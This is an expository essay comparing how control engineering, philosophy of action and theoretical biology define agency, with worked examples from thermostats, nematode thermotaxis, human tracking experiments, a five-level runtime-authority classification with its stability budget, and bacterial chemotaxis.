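# Agency in control systems: how engineering, biology and AI research define it

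## Control, goals and the words missing between mechanism and mind

In a control system, one part measures something and adjusts another part according to the measurement. In the most general philosophical usage, an agent is a being that can act. The two ideas overlap a good deal. A bacterium swimming toward sugar, a rat in a maze and a language agent (a language model joined to software that gives it memory and tools and runs it in a loop) all adjust something according to what they detect, and at least some researchers call each of them an agent. A thermostat does this too, but hardly anyone calls it an agent. Engineers, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers differ on which systems count as agents, and they use words such as "goal", "control" and "autonomous" in different senses.

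A thermostat that controls a gas furnace can be described in at least three ways. In physical terms, a metal strip bends as the air cools and closes an electrical contact; the current opens a valve, gas burns, and heat enters the room faster than it leaks out. In control terms, the room's temperature fell below the value on the dial, and the thermostat turned the furnace on to close the gap. Someone in the room may say instead that the thermostat wants the place warmer. All three descriptions predict that the furnace will come on. The physical description refers only to things like metal, current and gas, and no temperature in it counts as right or wrong. The control description adds a standard, perhaps 20°C, by which the room can be too cold, and the third also attributes a mind to the thermostat.

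Nobody needs to say that a thermostat wants something in order to explain what it does, but explaining an adult human's behavior without such language is more than anyone can manage. The disputes are about how to describe nearly everything else.

### The feedback loop

Engineers call a thermostat a controller, meaning a system that takes in a measurement and uses it to set a variable of another system. The other system is the controlled system, here the furnace and the room it heats. The variable is the control parameter, here the furnace's output. The thermostat measures the room's temperature and keeps it near a reference value, or setpoint. The error is the setpoint minus the measured temperature.

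A household thermostat allows some slack around the setpoint, because otherwise a noisy sensor or a fast-heating room would make the furnace flick on and off, a fault that engineers call chattering. The course notes *Relay Control* (2021) give the rule. Write *T* for the measured temperature, *r* for the setpoint and *d* for the slack on either side. At each reading:

- if *T* ≤ *r* − *d*, turn the furnace on;
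- if *T* ≥ *r* + *d*, turn it off;
- otherwise leave it as it was at the last reading.

In this example, a thermostat has a setpoint of 20°C and a slack of 0.5°C, so it turns the furnace on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. It reads the temperature every minute. The room starts at 19.0°C and, for simplicity, gains 0.2°C a minute with the furnace on and loses 0.1°C a minute with it off.

| Minute | Temperature (°C) | Error (°C) | Furnace after the reading |
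|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | +1.0 | on |
| 5 | 20.0 | 0 | stays on |
| 8 | 20.6 | −0.6 | off |
| 14 | 20.0 | 0 | stays off |
| 19 | 19.5 | +0.5 | on |
| 24 | 20.5 | −0.5 | off |
| 34 | 19.5 | +0.5 | on |

From minute 19, the cycle repeats every fifteen minutes, with the furnace on for five and off for ten. The thermostat has the same reading and the same error at minutes 5 and 14, yet the furnace runs at only one of those times. The output depends on what happened earlier, so even this device has one bit of memory.

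Now someone opens a window, and the room loses an extra 0.1°C a minute. It gains only 0.1°C a minute with the furnace on and loses 0.2°C a minute with it off. The furnace runs for ten minutes in every fifteen instead of five, and the temperature stays in the same band without anyone adjusting the thermostat. This is negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between the measured value and the reference value to reduce that gap. Engineers call the arrangement a closed loop because the furnace's effect on the room feeds back into the thermostat's next measurement.

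An open-loop controller does not measure the thing it affects. A timer that ran the furnace for five minutes in every fifteen would do as well as the thermostat while the window was shut, but with the window open it would let the room cool by 1.5°C in the first cycle. An electric toaster is also an open-loop device, because it heats for a set time whatever the state of the bread. The toaster, timer and thermostat are all automatic, meaning that they run without anyone's intervention, and a control textbook from Pearson uses the household thermostat to illustrate the word. "Automatic" does not mean the same as "autonomous", which has several senses.

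### Purpose as feedback

Closed loops are much older than the theory of them. James Watt's steam engines kept a steady speed with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that swung outward as the engine sped up and so closed the throttle. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, proposed that loops of this kind explain purpose. The essay grew out of wartime work on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns, which had to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

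Teleology, the explanation of events by their ends, had a bad reputation at the time, chiefly because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as teleological if it is controlled by the difference between the behaving object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose. This difference, called the error, exists in the present, so no later event has to cause an earlier one.

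They reached this definition by classifying behaviour from the outside, regardless of what the object is made of. Active behaviour draws its energy from the object itself, unlike the flight of a thrown stone. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A clock fails this test because, although someone designed it for a purpose, its hands move toward no final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes. Some purposeful behaviour can't be corrected once it has begun. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for a nerve signal to travel from eye to brain to muscle and alter the movement. Behaviour that is guided by feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse will be.

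Rosenblueth and colleagues drew evidence from neurology. A patient with damage to the cerebellum shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target in the same way, each correction larger than the last. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. They did not test this analogy, but it showed how an engineer's account of a failing machine could apply to a person. They concluded that the same analysis of behaviour works for machines and organisms, and that no difference in kind between the two had yet appeared.

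By this standard the thermostat and its furnace behave purposefully, in the way the amoeba does rather than the cat. The definition leaves open whose purpose it is. It also doesn't specify who does the interpreting in "may be interpreted", a phrase Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted was vague. They defended it by pointing to voluntary action, taking it as a physiological fact that a person who decides to drink selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. The argument is fair about people, but it does not settle whether 20°C is the thermostat's goal or only the goal of whoever turned the dial. Philosophers soon objected to the essay, among them Taylor in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and two of its three authors returned to the subject in 1950.

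### Action as intention

Philosophers of action started from the adult human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces what it calls the standard conception of action to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). On this conception, intentional action is fundamental, and everything else that counts as action derives from it. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, though not intentionally, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason.

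The standard theory adds that something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. These states are typically a desire for some end, a belief that the movement will bring it about and, in later versions of the theory, an intention to make the movement. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes. A waiter might want to drop a tray to create a diversion and become so nervous at the thought that it slips from his hands. His desire and belief cause the fall, but he does not drop the tray intentionally. The theory's defenders have had great trouble saying exactly what the right way is.

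On this theory, a thermostat does not perform actions, because it has no beliefs or desires to cause its switching. Jason Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, illustrates the same divide with Old Faithful, the geyser in Yellowstone. We can ask for the reason Old Faithful erupted this morning, just as we can ask for the reason a person stood up. But we can also ask what the person's own reason was, and the geyser has none. Winning starts from this distinction, which leaves open what sort of physical organisation gives a system reasons of its own.

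The standard theory has difficulty with small animals. Most of its proponents think that beliefs and desires represent the world as being a certain way, and that an agent can combine them as premises in reasoning. Davidson thought that this requires language, and that only humans therefore have such states. On his view the theory excludes cats, whereas the engineers' 1943 definition counts even a torpedo as purposeful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as clearly too demanding as an account of all agency, since some organisms seem to act without representing anything. Its defenders can reply that it was only ever meant to explain one important kind of agency, but the other kinds would still need an account.

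### What lies between

In "The Emergence of Thought" (1999), Davidson considers a child who has a few words and utters them in suitable situations. An observer can describe the child's neurology, movements and sounds, or describe the child as if it were an adult, with beliefs it very likely does not yet have. Davidson writes that we have many vocabularies for describing nature as mindless, and a mentalistic vocabulary for describing thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". He thinks this gap is especially clear when people speak of the "intentions" and "desires" of simple animals, which they do because they have no better way to explain the animals' behavior.

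The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, is a good test case because its best-studied behaviour is so close to a thermostat's. In *Neural Coding of Thermal Preferences in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, Matsuyama and Mori (2020) raised worms at 20°C, kept them at that temperature for another three hours with or without food, and then let them crawl for an hour on a plate that was warmer at one end. Well-fed worms moved toward the temperature at which they had grown up, but starved worms were no longer attracted to it. Matsuyama and Mori write that the worms "prefer" a temperature that goes with food and assign it a "hedonic value", which in ordinary English would mean that it feels good to them. They did not test whether the worms feel anything. They measured where the worms went and, in other worms that they held still, how two kinds of neuron responded as the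 temperature rose and fell. Starvation changed the timing of one neuron's response relative to the other's.

Other biologists describe the same behaviour in control terms. *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis* (2006) describes the worm as storing a "set-point" that matches the temperature at which it was raised, with its nervous system comparing the current temperature to that set-point. Worms above the set-point crawl toward the cold, and worms close to it crawl along lines of equal temperature. The worm resembles a thermostat only loosely. The 2006 paper found that worms below the set-point showed no bias in either direction, while the review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* (2019) reports that worms a few degrees below it move toward warmth if the gradient is shallow. The review also reports that starved worms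 stop moving away from warmth but still follow lines of equal temperature. It puts the worm's "memory" in quotation marks.

A purely mechanical description is also possible. The worm's main temperature-sensing neurons respond only above a threshold. Moving from cold to warm raises that threshold within minutes, through processes that depend on calcium and the signalling molecule cGMP (*The AFD-expressed SRTX-1 GPCR does not contribute to AFD thermosensory functions*, 2024).

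Each way of describing the worm has a drawback. The chemistry may be entirely correct, but it omits that the movement tends to bring a fed worm back to conditions in which it found food. "Set-point" captures a standard, but it applies to the thermostat in the same sense, so it doesn't distinguish the worm from the thermostat. "Prefers" does distinguish them, but it claims too much, at least if a preference is something that can serve as a premise in reasoning. Biologists and philosophers have tried weaker words. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, for example, has argued that an explanation by desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one by drives, which need not represent anything. New words may not be enough, though. Stephen Butterfill, in his lecture notes *Davidson's Challenge*, sees more than a shortage of terms, because both common sense and theory built their tools for describing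 minds around fully developed adults.

One response is to use the language of control for everything from mechanisms to minds. The cognitive scientist Allen Newell did something like this in 1990 when he defined the mind as the control system that guides a behaving organism. Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, object that this definition gives a mind to every animal with a nervous system and leaves out meaning. Winning, who quotes Davidson's passage, aims at a "more neutral vocabulary" in which biologists, roboticists, economists and moral philosophers could compare what they mean by an agent. Davidson suspected that the gap might never close, because beliefs, desires and intentions make sense only together. It remains in dispute whether a single vocabulary can describe both thermostats and people without leaving out the person's mind or attributing one to the thermostat.

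A vocabulary of that kind would still have to distinguish control that belongs to the system carrying it out from control that belongs to whoever built, set or described the system. A householder chooses the thermostat's 20°C. The worm's 20°C comes from its own past, and whether that temperature attracts it depends on its last few hours of feeding, which makes the standard seem more like the worm's own. But the experimenters chose the incubator's temperature, and some thermostats now adjust their own setpoints based on past use. The word "autonomous" does not help much because, as Winning notes, it can describe a robot that sets its own top-level goals, a robot that merely functions unaided, or a person who makes her own decisions. Winning uses it in yet another sense, which depends on whether the system has its own standard for what counts as control.

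## The engineering view: agency as authority over the control loop

An engineer can ask how much agency a system has without deciding whether it has beliefs or desires. An observer of a control loop can measure what the system senses, the value it tends to hold, how strongly and with what delay it corrects errors, and which of its own settings change while it runs. Two people who disagree about whether a worm has preferences can still agree on these measurements. A definition of agency based on them would apply in the same way to a thermostat, a worm and a language agent.

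### Organisms that control what they sense

The engineer William Powers began to describe living things as control systems in the 1950s. In his perceptual control theory, an organism is a set of negative-feedback loops, each of which holds something the organism senses near a reference value. Behaviour is whatever movement keeps it there. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), Powers complained that psychologists had misread the engineers' diagrams. The diagrams label the reference value an "input" because the user of a machine sets it from outside, and psychologists took the word to mean a stimulus. Powers held that processes inside the organism, not an outside user, set its reference values, and he wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose". The 1943 essay on purpose and feedback had left open whose purpose a loop serves, and Powers's account gives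 an answer for organisms.

Powers also insisted that a feedback loop controls its input, not its output. A driver in a gusting wind keeps the view of the lane steady by constantly moving the steering wheel. The same idea can be used to predict how animals press a lever for food. Suppose an animal acts to keep its supply at two pellets a minute. If each pellet requires ten presses, it should press twenty times a minute, and if the requirement doubles, it should press forty times. If the experimenter adds two free pellets a minute, it should stop. Powers reported that animals do press faster as the requirement rises and press less when given free food, though he acknowledged that the pattern would not hold when each pellet required very many presses.

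In one of Powers's own experiments, the subject held a single handle and watched four short bars of light move up and down side by side on a screen. The handle pushed the first and third bars one way and the second and fourth the other way, by equal amounts. A computer also gave each bar its own slowly varying random push, which the subject could detect only by watching the bar move. Powers asked the subject to pick any one bar and hold it steady.

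The handle always moved all four bars, so watching the subject's hand would not reveal which one the subject had picked. Powers calculated how much each bar would wander if the handle and the random pushes were unrelated, and compared that with how much it actually wandered. Only the chosen bar wandered far less than expected. He then found that covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, while covering any other bar had no effect. This procedure, which he called the test for the controlled quantity, identifies what a system is controlling without relying on the system to report it.

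A simpler version with one bar shows why the fit is so close. The bar's position is the handle's position plus the disturbance. If the handle moves *G* units against each unit of error, then

error = disturbance ÷ (1 + *G*).

Powers estimated *G*, the strength of the loop, at 30 or more for most practised subjects, so only about 3% of the disturbance reached the bar. In one-minute runs, the bar typically stayed within about 2% of the full scale of its target. The handle's movements correlated above 0.99 with the invisible disturbance and below 0.1 with the visible bar. An experimenter looking for the stimulus that drives the hand would therefore rule out the bar's position, even though it was the only thing the subject could see.

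Later researchers measured the reference value. For *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (2017), Parker, Tyson and colleagues had 20 people follow a moving target through 45 one-minute runs, the last 15 a week after the rest. They fitted a control loop with four adjustable numbers to each person. One was the reference value, the gap the person was apparently trying to keep between cursor and target, which may not be zero even when people are told to keep the cursor on the target. These values differed between people and stayed fairly stable within each person. A model fitted in the first session reproduced the same person's movements a week later with an error of 1.82% of the target's range. Models fitted to other people had an error of 1.91%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the task and the general form of the loop.

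Position feedback alone does not explain all tracking. A hand needs roughly a tenth of a second to respond to what the eye sees. Yet *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (Parker, Weightman and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28 people lagged a smoothly oscillating target by only 54 milliseconds on average, compared with 221 for an irregular one. At realistic delays, a loop that used the target's speed to project its position forward fitted the smooth case better than position feedback alone. It was still a negative-feedback loop, but it controlled an estimate of where the target would be.

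Single loops can't account for much behaviour, so Powers stacked them in layers. *AppraisalCloudPCT*, a paper on emotion models for robots, explains that each layer defines the reference signal for the layer below. Someone lifting a cup to drink holds "cup at lips" as a reference at one level. The loop at that level sets changing references for the arm's position, and the arm's loops set references for the muscles. *People as Living Things* describes an experiment in which Rick Marken and Powers reversed the handle's effect without warning in the middle of a tracking run. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and a one-loop model both drove the cursor the wrong way, faster and faster. Then the person recovered, but the model did not until Marken and Powers gave it a second level that could reverse the direction of the first.

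The main criticism is that people create errors, or gaps between goal and performance, as well as remove them. Locke (1991), in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, pointed out that someone who mainly wanted to reduce the gap could simply lower the goal to match the performance, or have no goals at all. People more often set a target they have not reached, work toward it, and then set a harder one. Control theorists answer that a higher loop sets the harder target. Locke replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because it doesn't explain why a gap-reducing system would have a hierarchy of goals. He and the psychologist Albert Bandura repeated the criticism in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*, says he answered it with a full-length review in 2005 and again in 2012.

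Locke's objection weakens control theory as a complete account of human motivation more than it weakens the tracking results. It doesn't undermine the test for the controlled quantity, but that test identifies what a system is holding steady now and reveals little about how the system came to control that quantity rather than another.

### Agency as runtime authority

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, make the power to change such things the definition of agency. They are engineers at McGill University who study AI systems inside feedback loops, such as those in vehicles and robots, and they ask which parts of the loop the AI may alter while it is running. They write the controller's action as

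*u*(*t*) = π_α(*I*(*t* − τ); θ, ζ).

Here *u* is the control input, meaning the quantity that the controller sets, for example a boiler's heat output. *I* is the information available to the controller, which includes measurements, memory, the results of any software tools it has called, and messages from people or other agents. The delay τ appears because the controller acts on information that is already slightly old. Four decision variables determine how the information becomes an action:

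- θ, the controller's parameters, meaning its internal settings, such as how strongly it reacts to an error;
- α, which controller is in use, out of a family of them;
- *c*, the workflow, meaning how components such as sensors, estimators and planners connect to one another;
- ζ, the goal descriptor, which specifies the objective and can include a setpoint.

This definition equates a system's agency with its runtime authority, the set of decision variables that its own processes change during operation. Memory, tool results and messages influence the system's decisions but do not count as decision variables. Choices designers made before deployment, such as which tools the system may call, are not part of its agency.

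Eslami and Yu distinguish agency from autonomy, which they define as generating control inputs without outside intervention under a fixed arrangement. Autonomy in this sense is close to what "automatic" means for a thermostat, and a fully autonomous system may have no agency.

The classification sorts systems into five levels. In the table, *d* stands for the goal, controller and workflow together, and τ stands for a delay that can differ from row to row.

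| Level | What the system can change while running | Equation that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | θ and *d* constant |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | rate of change of θ = Φ(θ, *I*(*t* − τ)) |
| 3 | Which ready-made option it uses | (α, *g*) = Σ(*I*(*t* − τ)), where *g* picks a preset goal |
| 4 | How its components connect | *u* = Π(*I*(*t* − τ); θ, ζ, *c*(*t*)) |
| 5 | Its goals and overall design | rate of change of *d* = Ω(*I*(*t* − τ), *d*), with *d* inside an allowed set |

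At Level 1, a controller that heats a school supplies 10 kilowatts for every degree the building is below its target of 20°C. It may also lower the target to 16°C at night, provided that the designer set the timetable. At Level 2, the controller records how fast the building cools, and after a windy week it raises the heat it supplies from 10 to 14 kilowatts per degree.

A Level 3 controller also has a planner that fetches a weather forecast and heats the building ahead of a cold morning. It decides when to use the planner and when to use the simple rule, and it can choose between preset goals for term and holidays. At Level 4, the controller can rearrange its own parts. If the sensor in the hall sits in the sun and reads too high, the controller disconnects it and inserts a component that estimates the hall's temperature from the neighbouring rooms.

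At Level 5 the controller may replace the goal of 20°C everywhere with one of keeping occupied rooms at 19°C while burning a tenth less gas, and assemble a new control scheme to pursue it. The allowed set limits these changes and might, for instance, rule out any scheme that lets the pipes freeze.

### Stable alone, unstable together

Engineers usually use a Lyapunov function to prove that a control loop is stable. This function, *V*, measures how far the system is from its target and is zero only there. If *V* shrinks steadily at some rate γ, the system returns to its target after a disturbance. The freedoms of adaptation, delay and switching each slow this decrease.

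Adaptation does so because *V* depends on the controller's parameters as well as on the temperature, so changing the parameters can raise *V* even while the temperature is improving. With delay, the controller responds to an earlier state of the building. With switching, two controllers can each bring the school to 20°C but measure error differently, so a boiler full of very hot water may be acceptable by one measure and a large error by the other. *V* can therefore jump by up to a factor ν at each switch. After *N* switches in a time *t*, *V* is at most ν^*N* × e^(−γ*t*) times its starting value. It is sure to shrink in the long run only if the average time between switches is longer than (ln ν)/γ.

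A controller that always picks whichever method looks best at the moment can break this rule. If its parameters are still changing, the method that looks best may change too, and the controller switches again before the last disturbance has died away. The building then never settles, even though each choice is sensible by itself.

Eslami and Yu combine these costs, and those of Levels 4 and 5, in one sufficient condition for stability, given here in slightly simplified notation:

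γ > *L*₁ρ + *L*₂η + βτ + (ln ν₁)/*W*₁ + (ln ν₂)/*W*₂

Here ρ is the fastest rate at which parameters change, η is the same for goals and other continuously changing parts of the design, and τ is the largest total delay. *W*₁ is the average wait between changes of controller, *W*₂ is the average wait between rewirings, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the corresponding jumps. *L*₁, *L*₂ and β measure how sensitive *V* is to each kind of change. Eslami and Yu call the inequality a stability budget because every term on the right uses up part of the same γ.

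The constants from the simulations (γ = 0.609, *L*₁ = 0.8, β = 2.5 and a single jump factor of 2.2) show how the budget can run out. If the parameters adapt at a rate of 0.3, the delay is 0.08 seconds and the controller switches every 2 seconds, then adaptation uses 0.24, delay 0.20 and switching 0.39. Each fits within the budget of 0.609, but together they total 0.83. The condition is conservative, so exceeding the budget removes the guarantee of stability without proving that the system is unstable.

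Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with two modes, each stable by itself. With no adaptation and no delay, the theory requires more than 1.30 seconds between switches. They report that the simulated system became unstable when the wait fell below about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. The necessary wait grew as they lengthened the delay. This is good evidence that delay and switching interact, since a switching rate that was safe without delay became unsafe with it. In a separate simulation, they alternated between two working control architectures, and the system became unstable only when they switched frequently.

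They then ran adaptation, delay and switching together, once within the budget and once far outside it.

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Delay | 0.03 s | 0.20 s |
| Wait between switches | 4.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left from 0.609 | +0.217 | −4.662 |

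The first run settled at its target and the second diverged. The margin was negative before the divergence became visible, which suggests that engineers could use it as a warning. But the two runs only weakly support the claim about combinations, because in the unstable run adaptation and switching each exceeded the budget several times over on their own. Eslami and Yu's equation for the physical system also doesn't contain the adapting parameter, so under that equation only switching and delay could have caused the divergence.

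The recommended remedy for switching that is too fast is the one household thermostats use against chattering, a gap between the thresholds for switching in each direction. If the controller's preference between two methods has to move from +*h* to −*h* before the controller switches, and can't move faster than *M* per second, then at least 2*h*/*M* seconds pass between switches.

The condition has two limits when applied to AI systems. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that engineers may find constants such as *L*₁ hard to establish when a language model makes the decisions. Also, under the theorem, the parameters and the continuously changing goal variables converge to fixed values along with everything else, so it covers a Level 5 controller whose goals settle but not one that keeps revising them.

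### A program that rewrites its own setpoint

Runtime authority measures what a system may change while it runs, regardless of how well or why it changes it. If one added line of code makes the school's Level 1 controller set its setpoint to the latest temperature reading, the error is always zero, so the boiler never comes on and the school cools to the outdoor temperature. Locke said a pure error-reducer would choose this manoeuvre. The program also now generates its own goal during operation, a kind of authority that Eslami and Yu reserve for Level 5. By contrast, a controller that works through a detailed model of the building's heat flow every minute stays at Level 1 if its design is fixed.

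The hierarchy is cumulative, so a Level 5 system must also be able to adapt, switch and rewire itself. A program with one extra line can do none of these and so does not qualify. But the problem remains, because a slightly longer program could change all four decision variables at random.

The defender could instead require that the changes do some good. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) say a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and, when that relation changes, adapts in a way that maintains or improves its performance. They exclude the thermostat, and the one-line program also fails because it has no representation of what heating does. But performance has to be judged against an objective, and Miehling and colleagues say their definition concerns a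 system's freedom in how it pursues a goal that is already specified. A Level 5 system changes the goal, so someone has to decide which goal to judge it by.

Perceptual control theory's answer to that is the reference value one level up. A householder who turns the heating down because of the gas bill is lowering one standard to meet another, whereas the one-line program has no second standard. This answer fails at the top of the hierarchy, where there is no higher loop to judge the reference value, so Locke's complaint applies again there.

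The best reply is that a high rank isn't praise. Eslami and Yu wanted to know what type of system an engineer has to analyse once an AI has been given this kind of authority. For that purpose, the one-line program deserves its high rank, because anything that can overwrite the setpoint of a school's heating needs checking, and a stupid program perhaps needs it most. Read this way, the definition does not imply that the program is clever or that the control is the program's own.

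A system's level still depends on where someone draws the line between its design and its passing state. A household thermostat is at Level 1 if we describe it as a fixed rule with one bit of memory. But we can also describe the same device, with the same behaviour, as a simple switch that moves its own threshold, up to 20.5°C when the furnace comes on and down to 19.5°C when it goes off. Under this description, it selects between two preset goals according to what it measures, as a Level 3 system does. Engineers can avoid the ambiguity by listing the decision variables in advance from the design documents, so that anyone using the same list arrives at the same level. This method isn't available for a worm, which has no design documents.

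## The biological view: agency as self-maintenance and internal control

A bacterium has no design specification, so biologists who call it an agent need another way to decide what belongs to the system and what counts as success for it. One group of theorists derives both from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves. Under a rival account, agency depends on whether the structures that guide a thing's movement lie inside it or around it.

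### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. A norm here is any standard that the system can meet or fail to meet. They expect few people to dispute this description, and they draw three conditions for agency from it.

The condition of individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because an observer finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some systems must draw their own boundaries, as a living cell does when it makes its membrane. A gas in a container fails this condition because it doesn't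 make the walls that enclose it. Most robots also fail it, because their parts are treated as one thing by their designers and users, not by the robots themselves.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. It is tempting to define this by energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and still steers. Statistics don't capture it either. After the first split second, a person diving off a cliff moves almost exactly like a person falling off it, yet only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker, which is that the agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. If *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment, then

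- d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

*Q* stands for all the conditions on the exchange between agent and environment, *p* for those the agent can alter, and *T* for the limited time in which it does so. The two influence each other symmetrically, except that the change in *p* depends on the agent's state alone. The diver's leg muscles change *p* once, when they push her off the rock, and gravity then pulls her down.

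Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a norm of its own, so an observer's judgment that a movement went well isn't enough. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease doesn't meet this requirement because, although it starts in the person's own body, it doesn't serve any norm that the body generates.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases, and only the bacterium meets all three.

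| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the least reliable of the three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a changed condition or as an ordinary variable. Depending on that choice, a household thermostat can be described either as a fixed rule or as a switch that moves its own threshold. If asymmetry can't reliably exclude the thermostat, then excluding it depends on individuality and normativity.

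### Organisational closure

The philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio ground both conditions in what they call organisational closure. In their account, a constraint is a part that channels a process while staying much the same itself. An enzyme speeds up a reaction, for example, and a blood vessel directs the flow of blood. An organism has closure because each of its constraints needs at least one other for its production or repair, and helps to produce or repair at least one other. In a cell, the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work, and some of those enzymes make the fats that form the membrane. The organism is still open in the sense that matter and energy constantly pass through it.

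Mossio and Bich, in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call this self-determination, because the effects of the system's activity help determine the conditions of its own existence. Barandiaran and colleagues include a similar idea in their formal definition of agency. On their definition, a system is an agent if it is a network of processes that would each run down in isolation, and if it alters its exchange with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. They call such a network "autonomous", using the word differently from both the engineers and Winning.

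Closure is meant to give a system norms of its own. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses closure to define a part's function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping helps maintain the organism, which maintains the heart, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is not. A heart that pumps badly fails by a standard that comes from the organism rather than from a doctor.

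The argument can also apply to the whole organism. Its parts decay, and it ceases to exist unless its own activity replaces them. So whether a behavior helps keep the organism going does not depend on an observer. Barandiaran and colleagues infer that there is something the organism ought to do for itself. A rock has no such norm because it persists without any activity of its own.

Critics can accept that organisms maintain themselves without concluding that persisting is good for them. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting and vaporising its own wax, but nobody thinks it ought to burn. Closure theorists exclude the flame because it has no distinct parts that maintain one another. *On the naturalisation of teleology* raises a harder case, autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up their own production. It argues that such reactions can have the defining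 features of a self-producing system without having any purpose, and that closure doesn't identify who or what ultimately benefits. Closure does support the claim that a cell must take in food if it is to persist, but the claim that persisting is good for the cell needs a further premise.

Closure alone would also fail to keep a cell going if conditions changed much. Moreno and Mossio therefore require that a living system can modify its own organisation in response. Bich (2024) makes this regulation central, arguing that it better captures the active side of organisms and applies to real cases as well as minimal models.

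Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things. They think a habit or a pattern of brain activity might sustain itself in a similar way and so generate norms that are not about survival. Barandiaran has since applied the account to language models with Almendros. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

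### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella, each driven by its own motor. When the motors all turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a nearly random direction. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown, who tracked single cells under a microscope in 1972, found that a run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

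The cell cannot steer toward food, but it can delay its next tumble while conditions are improving. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and runs last 1.5 seconds toward food and 1 second away from it. Each pair of runs then brings the cell 10 micrometres closer to the food. A pair takes 2.7 seconds, including two tumbles, so the cell moves about 2 millimetres toward the food in ten minutes. This movement along a chemical gradient is called chemotaxis.

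A short chain of molecules controls the tumbling:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. The receptors control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. Attractant makes CheA less active.
3. CheY that carries phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to reverse. Another protein soon strips the phosphate off, so the signal stays up to date.

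More attractant therefore means less CheY with phosphate and a longer run. With nothing else in place, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly ever tumble and could not detect whether things were still improving. It avoids this by resetting its receptors. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors at a steady rate *r*. Another removes them, mainly from receptors that are active. The tags raise CheA's activity, which is the opposite of what attractant does. If *m* is the number of tags, *a* is the receptors' activity and *b* is the strength of removal, then in simplified form

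rate of change of *m* = *r* − *ba*.

The tags stop changing only when *a* = *r*/*b*. This value does not depend on the amount of attractant, so the cell eventually returns to the same rate of tumbling whatever the background level. Engineers call this integral feedback, because *m* adds up the error over time. The reset takes seconds to minutes, and until it finishes, the tags reflect the recent past. In effect, the cell compares the last second or so with the few seconds before it.

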